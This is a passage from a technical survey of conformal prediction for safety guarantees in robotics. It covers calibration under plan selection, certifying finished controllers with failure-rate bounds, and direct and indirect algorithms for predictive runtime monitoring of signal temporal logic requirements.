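More calibration runs would not help, because C is already correct for random plans. The failure rate rises because plans that look fast tend to be badly modelled. If travel time were unrelated to slip, the rate would stay at 4 per cent for any n. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) relates this to the "optimizer's curse", in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value is overestimated.

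One class of systems escapes the problem. Suppose the dynamics are linear and known, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, and only the distribution of the noise w_t is unknown. This is the setting of *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems* (2024). If the robot corrects its planned input by F times its current error e_t = x_t − x̂_t, the error follows

e_{t+1} = (A + BF)e_t + w_t.

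The plan no longer appears in the equation, so the errors are the same for every plan, as long as the noise itself does not depend on the plan. But slip at fast corners is nonlinear, as are most of the errors of a learned model.

### Calibrating on the plans the planner picks

The most direct remedy is to run the planner during calibration too. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) requires that the same procedure select the trajectory in calibration and deployment, and treats each whole drive session as one data point. In the delivery example, the calibration runs would then contain as many fast corners as the real deliveries, and C would rise to one metre.

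This works if the bound only certifies a plan the planner has already chosen. If the planner also uses C as a constraint, its plans and C depend on each other. Engineers can avoid this circularity by fixing a margin in advance, having the planner use it on every calibration problem, and checking whether the resulting C is within that margin. This procedure is close to certifying a finished controller. If C exceeds the margin, they need a larger margin and new runs.

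The remedy can also leave a system accepting very few outputs. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) measures this effect outside robotics, in programs that check the reasoning of language models. The system samples n chains of reasoning and keeps the one with the highest score. Calibrating on chains selected in the same way kept the guarantee valid for every n, but at n = 32 the checkers accepted on average at most 0.5 per cent of the chains in three of the four main settings.

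Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) give a more general theory in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. They prove that conformal prediction can in principle handle any joint distribution, including data shaped by the system's own choices, but describe the most general version as "exceedingly impractical to compute". They derive practical versions for specific kinds of shift, which they tested on optimisation and active learning, not on motion planning.

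### A bound that covers every feasible plan

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) treats each planning problem as one data point. A problem specifies the obstacles, the start, the goal and a time limit. Its score is the largest gap between planned and real positions over all plans that solve the problem according to the model.

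If C bounds this score, the real robot stays inside the tube for every such plan, so how the planner chooses among them doesn't affect the guarantee, as with the pedestrians. The guarantee is marginal over planning problems.

The gap between the planned and real paths can be much larger for the worst plan than for the one the robot needs, as one of their test systems shows. A simulated car drives at constant speed in an arena of 25 by 25 units, and the planner sets only its turn rate. The real car is 5 to 20 per cent slower than the model but turns in the same way. Its path is therefore a scaled-down copy of the plan, and the gap at each step is that percentage of the planned position's straight-line distance from the start.

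With a 20 per cent slowdown, a direct route to a goal 15 units away ends with a gap of three units. If time allows, a route that first visits the farthest corner also solves the problem. That corner can be 35 units away, which makes the gap seven units. Over random starting points, the exact score would give a C of roughly six units for δ = 0.1. The goal region has a radius of five units, so no plan would satisfy the tightened constraints.

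Natraj and colleagues avoid this because they can't compute the exact score. They approximate it with ten plans per problem, drawn from a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a planner that grows a tree of random motions until one branch reaches the goal. Ten random plans rarely include the worst one, so C stays small enough to use, but the proof that covers every feasible plan no longer applies.

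The approximation should still work for plans that resemble those ten. It is even conservative for them, because the score is the largest gap among ten plans while the robot executes only one. In deployment, however, the planner must satisfy the tightened constraints, which did not apply during calibration. The experiments also do not test the difficult case of a planner that searches for the optimal path, since an RRT stops once it finds a feasible one.

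Natraj and colleagues calibrated on 100 problems for each system and tested on another 100. One system was a simulated drone with random disturbances, and the planner modelled the drone with a neural network. With δ = 0.1, about 100 per cent of the executed plans reached the goal without a collision, compared with about 55 per cent when the planner ignored the model's errors. Both figures count only problems where the planner found a plan under the tightened constraints, and these may be easier than average.

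### Feedback that limits the error

The robots in those experiments carry out their planned inputs without correcting for errors on the way. D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, add a feedback controller that pulls the robot back towards the plan. A controller is contracting if, without disturbances, it shrinks the distance between any two trajectories by at least a fixed factor λ < 1 at each step. With V_t for the distance between the real and planned states, and d_t for the new disturbance,

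V_{t+1} ≤ λV_t + d_t.

If no disturbance exceeds d, the distance never exceeds d/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.21, as in the car simulation, this bound is 1.27d at any horizon. With λ = 1, the same inequality would allow a distance of 200d after 200 steps. Feedback should also reduce the harm done by selecting a plan, because a robot that slides at one corner recovers before the next.

The controller is a neural network and may fail to contract in some states, so D'Silva and Tsukamoto include any shortfall in d_t. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

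V_k ≤ d_{k−1} + λd_{k−2} + λ²d_{k−3} + …,

in which the latest disturbances count most. The score printed in the paper has the weights in the opposite order, so the earliest disturbances count most. For independent noise that acts in the same way at every step, the order does not affect the distribution of the sum. But with λ = 0.21, a contraction failure ten steps into the run would count for less than a millionth of its size.

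The calibration plans are random combinations of sine waves, while the deployed plan comes from an optimiser. The theorem requires an upper limit on the coverage lost through this difference, and the paper acknowledges that this limit cannot be known in advance. In its experiments, the paper treats the difference as minimal and makes no correction for it. Any correction would also have had to be small, because with K = 20 the highest level that gives a finite bound is 20/21, or 95.2 per cent. A target of 90 per cent can therefore absorb a loss of only about five percentage points.

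In the simulation, the car had to pass an obstacle and a wall within 200 steps. D'Silva and Tsukamoto ran the chosen plan 200 times under each of two noise distributions and compared it with a standard method that linearises the dynamics and treats the noise as Gaussian.

| | Contraction and conformal bound | Linearised, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Violations at the worst step, uniform noise | 0% | 10% |
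| Violations at the worst step, mixture of Gaussians | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| Average time to compute the plan | 1.67 s | 103.8 s |

The 10 per cent limit applied to each step separately, so the share of runs with a violation in at least one step could be higher than it appears from the table.

They also flew a small drone through a cluttered room 15 times, for 7.5 seconds each, and it stayed inside its tube every time. If the true failure rate were 18 per cent, 15 successes in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. For calibration, they sampled disturbances from a Gaussian distribution fitted to those in some trial flights, so the finite-sample guarantee holds for the fitted noise but not necessarily for the real drone.

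### Reachable sets for a fixed policy

Ma and colleagues use a policy as their controller, a function from states to control inputs that is fixed once training ends. There is then no plan left to choose, so calibration runs with the finished policy are exchangeable with later runs from the same distribution of starting states.

They also train a neural network to predict the next state. From a given start, they apply the policy and the network repeatedly to predict the whole run. Conformal bounds on the errors turn each predicted state into a reachable set, which should contain the true state at that step. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the start counts as verified. They calibrate on 1,000 runs with δ = 0.1, check N = 2,000 further starts, and bound the probability of a safe run from below by

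(v − √(ln(2/β)/(2N))) × (1 − δ) × (1 − β),

where v is the share of verified starts and β = 0.05. The square root, about 0.03, allows for the finite sample of starts. Even if every start passes, the formula certifies only 83 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the conformal bound holds with probability 1 − δ from every fixed start, but ordinary calibration gives this only on average over starts. The average is enough if we subtract δ from the first factor instead of multiplying by 1 − δ, because a run can be unsafe only if its start is unverified or its bound fails. If every start passes verification, this change lowers the result by only 0.3 percentage points.

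Ma and colleagues compared their policies with five other methods for safe reinforcement learning. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, their policy was verified for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, two of the other methods also had long guarantees, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay in place.

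The union bound and the weighted maximum gave almost the same result in most of the tasks, and the union bound did better for the two-dimensional drone. The policies had learned to keep their errors similar from step to step, so the weights had less to improve.

### Errors in the perceived position

A robot that locates itself with a camera may be off its planned path even when its estimated position is exactly on it. In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) bound the error of such estimates and build the bound into the controller.

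*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives each run one score, the largest estimation error at any sampling time. Calibration therefore requires the true states, for example from a motion-capture system. The resulting error bound no longer applies if the calibration runs stayed in well-lit corridors and the planner then takes a shortcut through a dark one.

The survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes an alternative that covers the whole state space. Engineers place a grid over it, take repeated sensor readings at each grid state z_j and compute a conformal bound C_j there. Lipschitz constants extend the bounds to the states in between. Let L_p limit how fast the sensor reading changes with the state, and L_e how fast the estimate changes with the reading. At a distance r from z_j, the estimate differs from the one at z_j by at most L_e L_p r, and the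 true state differs by r, so the error is at most

C_j + (L_e L_p + 1)r.

In a square room ten metres wide, a grid with ten-centimetre cells has 10,000 points, and no position is more than 0.07 metres from the nearest one. If L_e L_p = 3, the extra margin is at most 0.28 metres. With δ = 0.05 and a union bound over 20 steps, each point needs 399 readings, or about four million in total, before accounting for the robot's heading. Only a simulator can supply so many, and the simulated images must match real ones. The Lipschitz constants are another weak point, because a camera image can change abruptly when a pillar comes into view.

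Selection can also become a problem again, because some of the 10,000 bounds will be too small by chance, and a planner that favors places with small error bounds will tend to choose those places. A calibration-conditional guarantee for all grid points together would prevent this, but it would require even more readings.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues address the same difficulty for object detection in *Perceive With Confidence* (2025). They designed their calibration to remain valid when the planner's use of the detections changes which states the robot visits.

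### Planning inside a learned world model

Some recent planners work directly from camera images. They use a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to given actions. The network makes these predictions in a latent space, a compressed description of the images whose coordinates have no direct physical meaning.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the model's one-step error in latent space at level 1 − δ/T and computes how the errors spread over T steps under feedback. The result is a tube that the planner must keep clear of states that a trained classifier labels unsafe, and inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states.

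The ellipsoid addresses the selection problem by keeping the planner away from states unlike the calibration data. But it restricts only the states, so the planner can still choose actions that were rare in calibration. The theorem assumes that the errors during execution are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Calibration also uses individual transitions, which are not independent within a run.

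The tests compare the full method against the same planner without tubes and against a planner with no safety constraints. Each task had about 35 trials.

| Share of runs that stayed safe | With tubes | Without tubes | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm, limits on one joint | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gripper carrying a cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

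The tubes made no difference to safety for the two-jointed arm but a large difference in the other tasks. In the rope task, they only slightly reduced the share of runs that reached the goal, from 92 to 89 per cent.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the complete prediction instead of its parts. The system predicts a latent trajectory, converts it into a vehicle's physical motion and joins several of these predictions to cover the whole horizon. The score is the largest scaled error between the final prediction and the real motion, over all steps and coordinates. The errors of the separate stages can therefore combine in any way, and the method needs no union bound. A "shield" accepts an action only if the resulting tube around the predicted motion, followed by a braking manoeuvre, satisfies every constraint.

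Kim and colleagues used 1,000 calibration runs with δ = 0.05 and ran 96 trials of each of three simulated parking tasks. A car parked successfully in 84.4 per cent of trials, a tractor with a trailer in 82.3 per cent, and a car in a photorealistic car park in 99.0 per cent. None of the 288 trials had a collision or other violation. For the tractor, success fell to 72.9 per cent when the shield checked only the predicted path, without a tube. Without the shield, the tractor succeeded in 60.4 per cent of trials, and 34.4 per cent were unsafe.

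There were no violations in 288 independent trials, so the average violation rate in these tasks is probably below about 1 per cent. This is stronger evidence for the system as a whole than for the tube. The calibration runs contain actions recorded from experts and controllers, while the tractor's planner examines 3,840 candidate sequences in each cycle. Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once, so they have to assume exchangeability for the chosen plan.

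The guarantee also applies to a plan of up to 6.4 seconds executed without replanning, but the vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds and rarely depends on the later part of its tube. The paper reports only the outcomes of the parking trials. It does not test the assumption directly by measuring how often the selected plans would have left their tubes if executed in full.

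## Certifying a finished controller before deployment

The guarantees for planners in the last two sections rest on assumptions such as an exact motion model, a solver that always finds a plan, or errors that don't depend on the chosen plan. Engineers can test a finished controller without these assumptions. They freeze every part of it, from the camera software to the emergency braking, and run it under the conditions they expect in deployment. The recorded runs then include any wheel slip, solver failures and braking manoeuvres.

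### Scoring complete runs

The engineer writes the requirement as an STL formula, runs the system K times and gives each run the score −ρ, so that bad runs have high scores. The bound C is again the p-th smallest score. For a new run from the same source,

P(ρ ≥ −C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The bound gives a positive margin of −C when C is negative, but only limits the size of a violation when C is positive. The calculation uses only the recorded runs, so the controller can be a neural network of any size.

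Calibration runs must vary as much as deployment runs will. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) tests a neural controller on runs whose starting states and disturbances are drawn independently. It also assumes that disturbances are independent from step to step, which is not necessary for the proof.

In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues certify a neural network that balances a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. Over 228 steps, the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of vertical and the cart within 4.5 units of the centre. The robustness ρ is the smallest distance to either limit at any step. They set δ = 0.05 and repeat the experiment 500 times for each K.

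| Calibration runs K | Average C | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.11283 | 0.950 |
| 300 | −0.11283 | 0.956 |
| 500 | −0.11277 | 0.952 |

A bound of −0.113 means the pole stays within 0.087 radians (about five degrees) of vertical, less than half the permitted angle. The average C hardly changes with K, because extra runs mainly reduce how much C varies from one calibration set to another. All three coverage figures differ from 0.95 by no more than chance would explain.

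The formula for ρ compares an angle with a distance. A margin of 0.113 is more than half the permitted angle but only 2.5 per cent of the permitted distance, so the bound guarantees little about the cart's position. Dividing each margin by its limit would put both on the same scale without changing which runs pass. The engineer has to choose this scaling before calibration.

### Favourable bounds and failure rates

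With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, C is the 96th smallest score. Four runs score higher, so C can be negative even if all four failed. Statistical model checking, an older family of methods, usually ignores the margins and counts failures. Some of its algorithms, including those in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019), use the Clopper–Pearson bound. For four failures in 100 runs, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is 8.9 per cent, the failure rate at which four or fewer failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time.

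The same 100 runs therefore support both a 95 per cent guarantee and a failure rate of up to 9 per cent. Both figures come from the Beta distribution derived earlier for the coverage of a calibration set. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) states it for the probability that a new run scores above C, which follows Beta(r+1, K−r) if r of the K calibration runs score above C. For r = 4 and K = 100, the mean is 5/101, or 4.95 per cent, which the marginal guarantee uses, and the 95th percentile is 8.9 per cent, which matches the Clopper–Pearson bound.

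Conformal prediction fixes the number of runs above the bound in advance and finds the margin from the data, while Clopper–Pearson fixes the margin at zero and counts the failures. An engineer who wants to know how much clearance to expect on the next run needs conformal prediction. A regulator who will approve one controller for thousands of runs needs Clopper–Pearson or a calibration-conditional bound on the margin.

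A negative C does not prove that the failure rate is below δ. The marginal guarantee averages over all calibration sets, including those that give a positive C. A controller that fails in 8 per cent of runs has a 9 per cent chance of at most four failures in 100 runs, and if a team deploys it after such a result, it will still fail in 8 per cent of runs. If the team instead revises the controller after each unfavourable test without lowering its failure rate, and tests again on 100 fresh runs, the chance of at least one favourable result in ten tests is 61 per cent.

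Lindemann and colleagues also describe a conformal version of the failure count, in which each successful run scores −1 and each failed run scores 0. The smallest δ for which C = −1 is the number of failures plus one, divided by K + 1. Four failures in 100 runs again give 4.95 per cent. This is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit, because δ now depends on the data. It is slightly too high on average but can be too low for a particular set of runs.

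The earlier minimum of 59 runs for a calibration-conditional bound is also the number of failure-free runs that show 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. Allowing some failures requires more runs:

| Failed runs allowed | Runs needed for the marginal guarantee | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 59 |
| 1 | 39 | 93 |
| 2 | 59 | 124 |
| 4 | 99 | 181 |

The team must choose a row before testing. If it plans 59 runs but would extend the test to 93 after seeing one failure, a controller with a 5 per cent failure rate passes 7.5 per cent of the time instead of at most 5.

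Hypothesis tests suit a team that only needs to accept or reject a controller. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 2 per cent, and an unacceptable one, say 10 per cent, and is content with either result for rates in between. A test that accepts a controller with at most four failures in 100 runs wrongly rejects one with a 2 per cent failure rate 5.1 per cent of the time, and wrongly accepts one with a 10 per cent failure rate 2.4 per cent of the time. A sequential probability ratio test evaluates the evidence after every run and can stop early. With error rates of about 5 per cent each way, it accepts the controller if the first 35 runs all succeed. Conformal calibration requires K to be fixed in advance, so stopping as soon as C looks favourable would invalidate its guarantee.

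A team that wants to choose the margin after seeing the results can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, because its bound holds for all margins at once. With 1,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the true share of runs that reach any given margin is at most 3.9 percentage points below the observed share. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies the inequality to quantiles and to conditional value-at-risk.

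### Scenario optimisation

Control engineers already had a related method, scenario optimisation. It samples K situations, may discard r of them, and finds a design, such as a controller's gains, that meets a requirement in the rest. It then bounds the probability that the design violates the requirement in a new situation. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that split conformal prediction is scenario optimisation with a single design variable, C. The problem is to find the smallest C such that R(i) ≤ C for all but r runs, where r = K − p. The paper also points out that an earlier attempt to link the two methods chose r after seeing the samples, although the scenario bound it used requires r to be fixed beforehand.

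If the problem is convex and exactly d of the retained situations determine the solution, the average probability that a design with d variables violates a new situation is at most (r+d)/(K+1). Calafiore explains this by adding the new situation to the sample. The original design can violate it only if it would be one of the r situations discarded from the enlarged sample or one of the d that determine the design there. By exchangeability, this has probability (r+d)/(K+1).

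Engineers can therefore tune and certify a controller on the same runs, but the number of runs needed for a given guarantee grows with d, the number of tuned parameters. Tuning five gains on 99 runs, with none discarded, gives an average violation probability of at most 5 per cent. For the same guarantee, a neural network with 10,000 weights would need 199,999 runs, and the formula would not apply to it because its training problem is not convex. Conformal certification trains the controller on separate data and freezes it before calibration, so C is the only number fitted to the calibration runs.

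Calafiore also gives a rule for combining several certificates by adding their failure probabilities and, separately, their probabilities of an unlucky calibration set. For the cart-pole, separate bounds on angle and position, each with 97.5 per cent reliability and confidence, would together give 95 per cent reliability and confidence, with each margin in its own unit. Each bound would need at least 146 runs, compared with 59 for the single score, but both bounds could use the same runs.

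### Margins and rare failures

If one robot stays half a metre from every obstacle and another comes within a centimetre, but both complete 59 runs without a collision, they have the same failure count but different certified margins. If the simulator is known to overstate the clearance by at most ten centimetres in any run, subtracting ten centimetres from the margin gives a bound that is valid for the real robot. A shrinking margin can also reveal, before any collision, that a software update has made the controller worse.

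A large margin does not prove that failures are rarer than δ. A robot may clear every obstacle by half a metre in 99 per cent of runs and crash in the other 1 per cent because a sensor fails. At δ = 0.05, the bound does not show how bad the worst runs are. Estimating the probability of a crash from the margins of ordinary runs requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution, which conformal prediction is meant to avoid.

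Direct testing is impractical for failures that occur once in a million runs. A finite conformal bound at δ = 10⁻⁶ requires at least 999,999 runs, and 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below δ requires about three million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, three million runs take almost three years of continuous operation, and any change to the controller means starting again.

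Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed by making dangerous conditions more common and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose a drone crashes exactly when a strong gust and a sensor dropout occur in the same run, and each independently has a probability of one in a thousand. If the simulator independently produces each in half of all runs, a quarter of the runs crash. Each crash gets a weight of (0.001 × 0.001)/(0.5 × 0.5), or four in a million, so the estimated crash probability is 0.25 × 0.000004, which is one in a million. With a thousand runs, the standard error of this estimate is about 5 per cent of its value.

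The correction requires a model of how often gusts and dropouts occur. The engineer also has to know which conditions to make more common, because a thousand such runs may never show a crash with an unforeseen cause. Lindemann and colleagues mention importance splitting, which restarts simulations from states close to failure. It estimates the probability of a rare event by multiplying the probabilities of the more common steps that lead to it, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a million.

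### Predictions for a particular start

The certificates so far average over all starting states, but an operator often knows the state from which the next run will start. Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, use the starting state to predict a range for a fixed policy's future behaviour, which can be any quantity measured at every step, such as the cost so far. They train a model to predict a lower and an upper quantile for each step, then score further runs by their largest scaled distance outside this range. This score is much like the weighted maximum for prediction errors, and they use the resulting bound to widen the range at all steps.

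Dietterich and Hostetler ran one test on a simulated river network with seven sections, where a fixed policy removes tamarisk, an invasive plant, and plants native trees on a limited budget for 50 steps. They tried four values of δ and four dataset sizes. Coverage was never significantly below the target with the conformal correction, but always fell short without it. They also report excellent results on battles in the video game StarCraft 2 for a variant with a calibration-conditional correction.

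The guarantee still averages over starting states. At δ = 0.1, every tamarisk run that started with native plants in all seven sections left its predicted range. The guarantee allows this because only one run in 2,187 starts this way, as each section is equally likely to start empty, invaded or native. A test set of 5,000 runs would contain about two of them, too few to measure their failure rate precisely. Starts with two tamarisk plants and no native ones are more common, and 15.6 per cent of those runs left the range.

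Some users have a target and want to know the probability of reaching it. Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, use calibration runs to correct a model's predicted probabilities. For each run, they compute the probability the model gave to a result lower than the one that occurred. Suppose this probability was less than 10 per cent in 15 per cent of the runs. If the model then gives a new run a 10 per cent chance of earning less than some reward, the corrected chance is about 15 per cent. The formal guarantee applies to targets drawn at random from the distribution of results, so it does not cover every target a user might choose.

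In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) map which starting conditions are safe. They train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts ρ from the starting conditions and other simulation parameters, and calibrate a bound d on its error. They label a region safe if the predicted ρ is above d throughout, unsafe if it is below −d throughout, and unknown otherwise. For example, if d is one metre and a braking car's predicted clearance is at least two metres for every speed in a range, the range counts as safe. They split unknown regions and repeat the procedure, because a surrogate is usually more accurate over a smaller region.

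A label of "safe" means that most starts in the region are safe, weighted by how often they occur, so the region can still contain unsafe starts with a total probability below δ. Fan and colleagues note that running fewer simulations widens the interval but leaves the guarantee intact. Each region still needs at least 19 calibration runs of its own at δ = 0.05.

Only overestimates of ρ are dangerous when certifying safety. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) therefore gives a learned function a one-sided score equal to the predicted value minus the true value, or zero if the prediction is too low. Large underestimates then do not increase the bound.

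### Testing the coverage

Engineers with a simulator can test whether the whole procedure delivers the promised coverage. Lindemann and colleagues describe two tests. The first repeats the calibration N times and checks the bound on one fresh run each time. This test produced the coverage figures for the cart-pole. The second draws J test runs for each of the N calibration sets and measures the fraction that satisfy the bound. A histogram of the N fractions should resemble the Beta distribution.

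The histogram can show variation that the average does not show. Dietterich and Hostetler calibrated a simpler version of their method on 100 simulated datasets. At δ = 0.05, coverage averaged 0.950 but was below 0.95 for more than 5 per cent of the datasets, which a marginal guarantee allows.

A finite J makes the histogram wider than the Beta distribution. For the cart-pole, J was 400. With K = 500, the Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, and the test runs increase it to about 1.5. The exact reference is the beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for both sources of chance. Larger departures from it usually have one of a few causes:

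| Histogram | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Centre below 1 − δ | The team tuned the controller on the calibration runs, or the test runs are harder |
| Centre above 1 − δ | Many runs have equal scores, or the test runs are easier |
| Too wide | Runs in the same calibration set share conditions, so they contain less information than K independent runs |
| Two peaks | Different calibration sets come from different conditions, such as day and night |
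| Too narrow | The repetitions reuse the same calibration runs |

With N = 500, K = 500 and J = 400, the second test takes 450,000 runs, far more than a real robot can supply, so teams often split one pool of recorded runs at random many times instead. This checks the code but not whether the runs are exchangeable, because shuffling makes any dataset look exchangeable. The histogram will normally match the beta-binomial distribution even if all the runs come from the same afternoon.

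## Monitoring a run while it is in progress

A controller certified at 99 per cent may still fail in one run in a hundred, and the certificate doesn't identify which one. Monitoring a run in progress can often give a better indication of whether that run will fail. In their monitoring paper, Lindemann and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated system that satisfies a requirement about steps 150 to 250 in half of its runs. By step 100, the states observed so far allow a more confident forecast for that particular run.

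Runtime verification checks a requirement while the system is operating. A classical monitor takes the states observed up to step t and determines whether every possible continuation satisfies the requirement or every continuation violates it. Often neither is true, and the result is inconclusive. For example, an aircraft at 800 metres may or may not stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. In predictive runtime verification, a trajectory predictor extends the observed states far enough to evaluate the requirement, and the monitor computes the robustness ρ of the combined sequence.

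The forecast can be wrong, so the monitor needs a margin. Lindemann and colleagues give two algorithms for computing one. The direct algorithm calibrates the error in the predicted robustness, while the indirect algorithm calibrates the errors in the predicted states.

### The direct algorithm

The engineer fixes the step t in advance. Write ρ̂ for the robustness of the sequence that joins the observed states up to step t to the predicted states after it, and ρ for the robustness of the real run, which nobody knows until the run is over. For each calibration run, the engineer gives the predictor only the first t steps, computes ρ̂, and compares it with the recorded outcome:

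R = ρ̂ − ρ.

A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic. As usual, C is the p-th smallest of the K scores. The new run gets its score in the same way as the calibration runs, so R ≤ C with probability at least 1 − δ. Rearranging gives

P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The monitor clears the run if ρ̂ > C, because the lower bound on ρ is then positive. At δ = 0.05, the bound requires at least 19 calibration runs, regardless of the prediction horizon.

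### The indirect algorithm

The indirect algorithm starts from prediction regions for the future states. If the requirement depends on the H steps after t, the monitoring paper computes a radius C_τ for each future step τ at level 1 − δ/H. By the union bound, all H future states then lie within their radii of the predictions with probability at least 1 − δ.

The monitor next computes the worst robustness that these regions allow. For each predicate h(x) ≥ 0 in the formula, it uses the true value of h at steps already observed and the smallest value of h over the region at each future step. If this minimum is hard to compute, h(x̂_τ) − L C_τ is a valid lower bound, where L is the Lipschitz constant of h. The monitor then combines these values using the usual rules for robustness. Apart from negation, these rules take only minima and maxima, which cannot rise when their inputs fall, so the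 result is a lower bound on ρ whenever all the regions contain the true states. The monitor clears the run if this bound is positive.

The argument does not work for formulas with negations, because a lower bound on the robustness of φ gives an upper bound on the robustness of "not φ". The engineer therefore first rewrites the formula without negations, which is possible for every STL formula. For example, "not eventually altitude < 750" becomes "always altitude ≥ 750".

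### One requirement through both algorithms

For example, a monitor might check the requirement "always[0,5] altitude ≥ 750" for an aircraft at step 2, with δ = 0.05 and 99 calibration runs. It has observed three altitudes and predicts three more, with radii of 8, 25 and 45 metres for steps 3, 4 and 5.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude, observed or predicted | 800 | 780 | 770 | 764 | 772 | 790 |
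| Altitude − 750 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| Worst case within the region | 50 | 30 | 20 | 6 | −3 | −5 |

The forecast robustness ρ̂ is 14 metres, the smallest value in the second row. If the 95th smallest calibration score is 9 metres, the direct algorithm gives a lower bound of 14 − 9 = 5 metres and clears the run. The indirect algorithm uses the smallest value in the last row, which is −5 metres, so it does not clear the run.

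Part of the gap comes from the union bound. With H = 3 and 99 runs, each radius is the largest error recorded at that step. The radii also count errors in both directions, although an aircraft that flies higher than predicted is in no danger. The direct score includes only errors that change the minimum. An error of 30 metres at step 5 has no effect on that score if the aircraft is far above its lowest point by then, but the indirect algorithm still has to allow for the error.

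In return, the last row of the table shows that the aircraft is safe at step 3 but could be too low at steps 4 and 5, so a pilot or planner knows when to climb. Lindemann and colleagues suggest using this information to change the plan.

The indirect algorithm is also better suited to checking many requirements. Its prediction regions don't depend on the formula, so if they all contain the true states, the lower bounds for all formulas over those steps are valid. An operator can therefore add a requirement after seeing the forecast. The direct algorithm needs a new C for each formula, and if ten formulas are checked separately at δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one bound fails could be as high as 50 per cent.

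The direct algorithm is better for one or a few requirements known in advance, especially with little data or a long horizon. The indirect algorithm suits operators who need to know what will go wrong and when, or whose requirements change. Its radii can come from the weighted maximum instead of the union bound.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated F-16 manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. They randomised the starting altitude, speed and orientation. They trained a neural network on 1,520 runs to predict altitude from past altitude alone, and used 5,680 runs for calibration and 100 for testing. At step 230, the monitor had to determine whether the aircraft would stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds.

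With δ = 0.05, the direct bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs. The indirect bounds on robustness were visibly looser. Dividing δ equally across 200 steps gives each radius a failure probability of 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, each radius is the largest error recorded at its step, whereas the direct algorithm could leave 283 of the 5,680 scores above its bound.

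No test run failed after either algorithm had cleared it. The paper reports this as 100 out of 100 runs, but that count includes every run the monitor did not clear, so a monitor that cleared nothing would also have scored 100. The paper does not state how many runs were not cleared.

The second study used two neural network controllers that steer a car through a long left turn in the CARLA simulator. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, which defines a safe set and limits the controls so that the car stays inside it. In earlier tests, some runs had left the lane. One requirement was that the car stay within 2.25 units of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. The other was that, after drifting 1.25 units or more from the centre, it return within five seconds and then stay close for another five. For each controller, the study used 700 runs for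 training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing.

| Test runs out of 100 | Imitation learning | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the lane: bound held | 95 | 95 |
| Staying in the lane: cleared, then failed | 1 | 0 |
| Returning to the centre: bound held | 98 | 92 |
| Returning to the centre: cleared, then failed | 1 | 2 |

With so few runs, even 92 is compatible with the target of 95. Lindemann and colleagues ran only the direct algorithm here because CARLA runs in real time and data were scarce. At δ = 0.05, 200 runs allow a union bound over at most ten steps.

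Both algorithms assume that the monitored run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) relax this assumption.

### What a "safe" verdict means

The theorem for the direct algorithm reads: if ρ̂ > C, the run satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. This sounds like a promise about cleared runs, namely that at least 95 per cent of them will succeed. The proof shows something weaker. If the monitor clears a run and the run fails, then ρ̂ > C and ρ ≤ 0, so the score ρ̂ − ρ exceeds C. At most a share δ of all runs have such a score, and therefore

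P(cleared and fails) ≤ δ.

To get the failure rate among cleared runs, we have to divide by the share of runs that the monitor clears:

P(fails, given cleared) ≤ δ / P(cleared).

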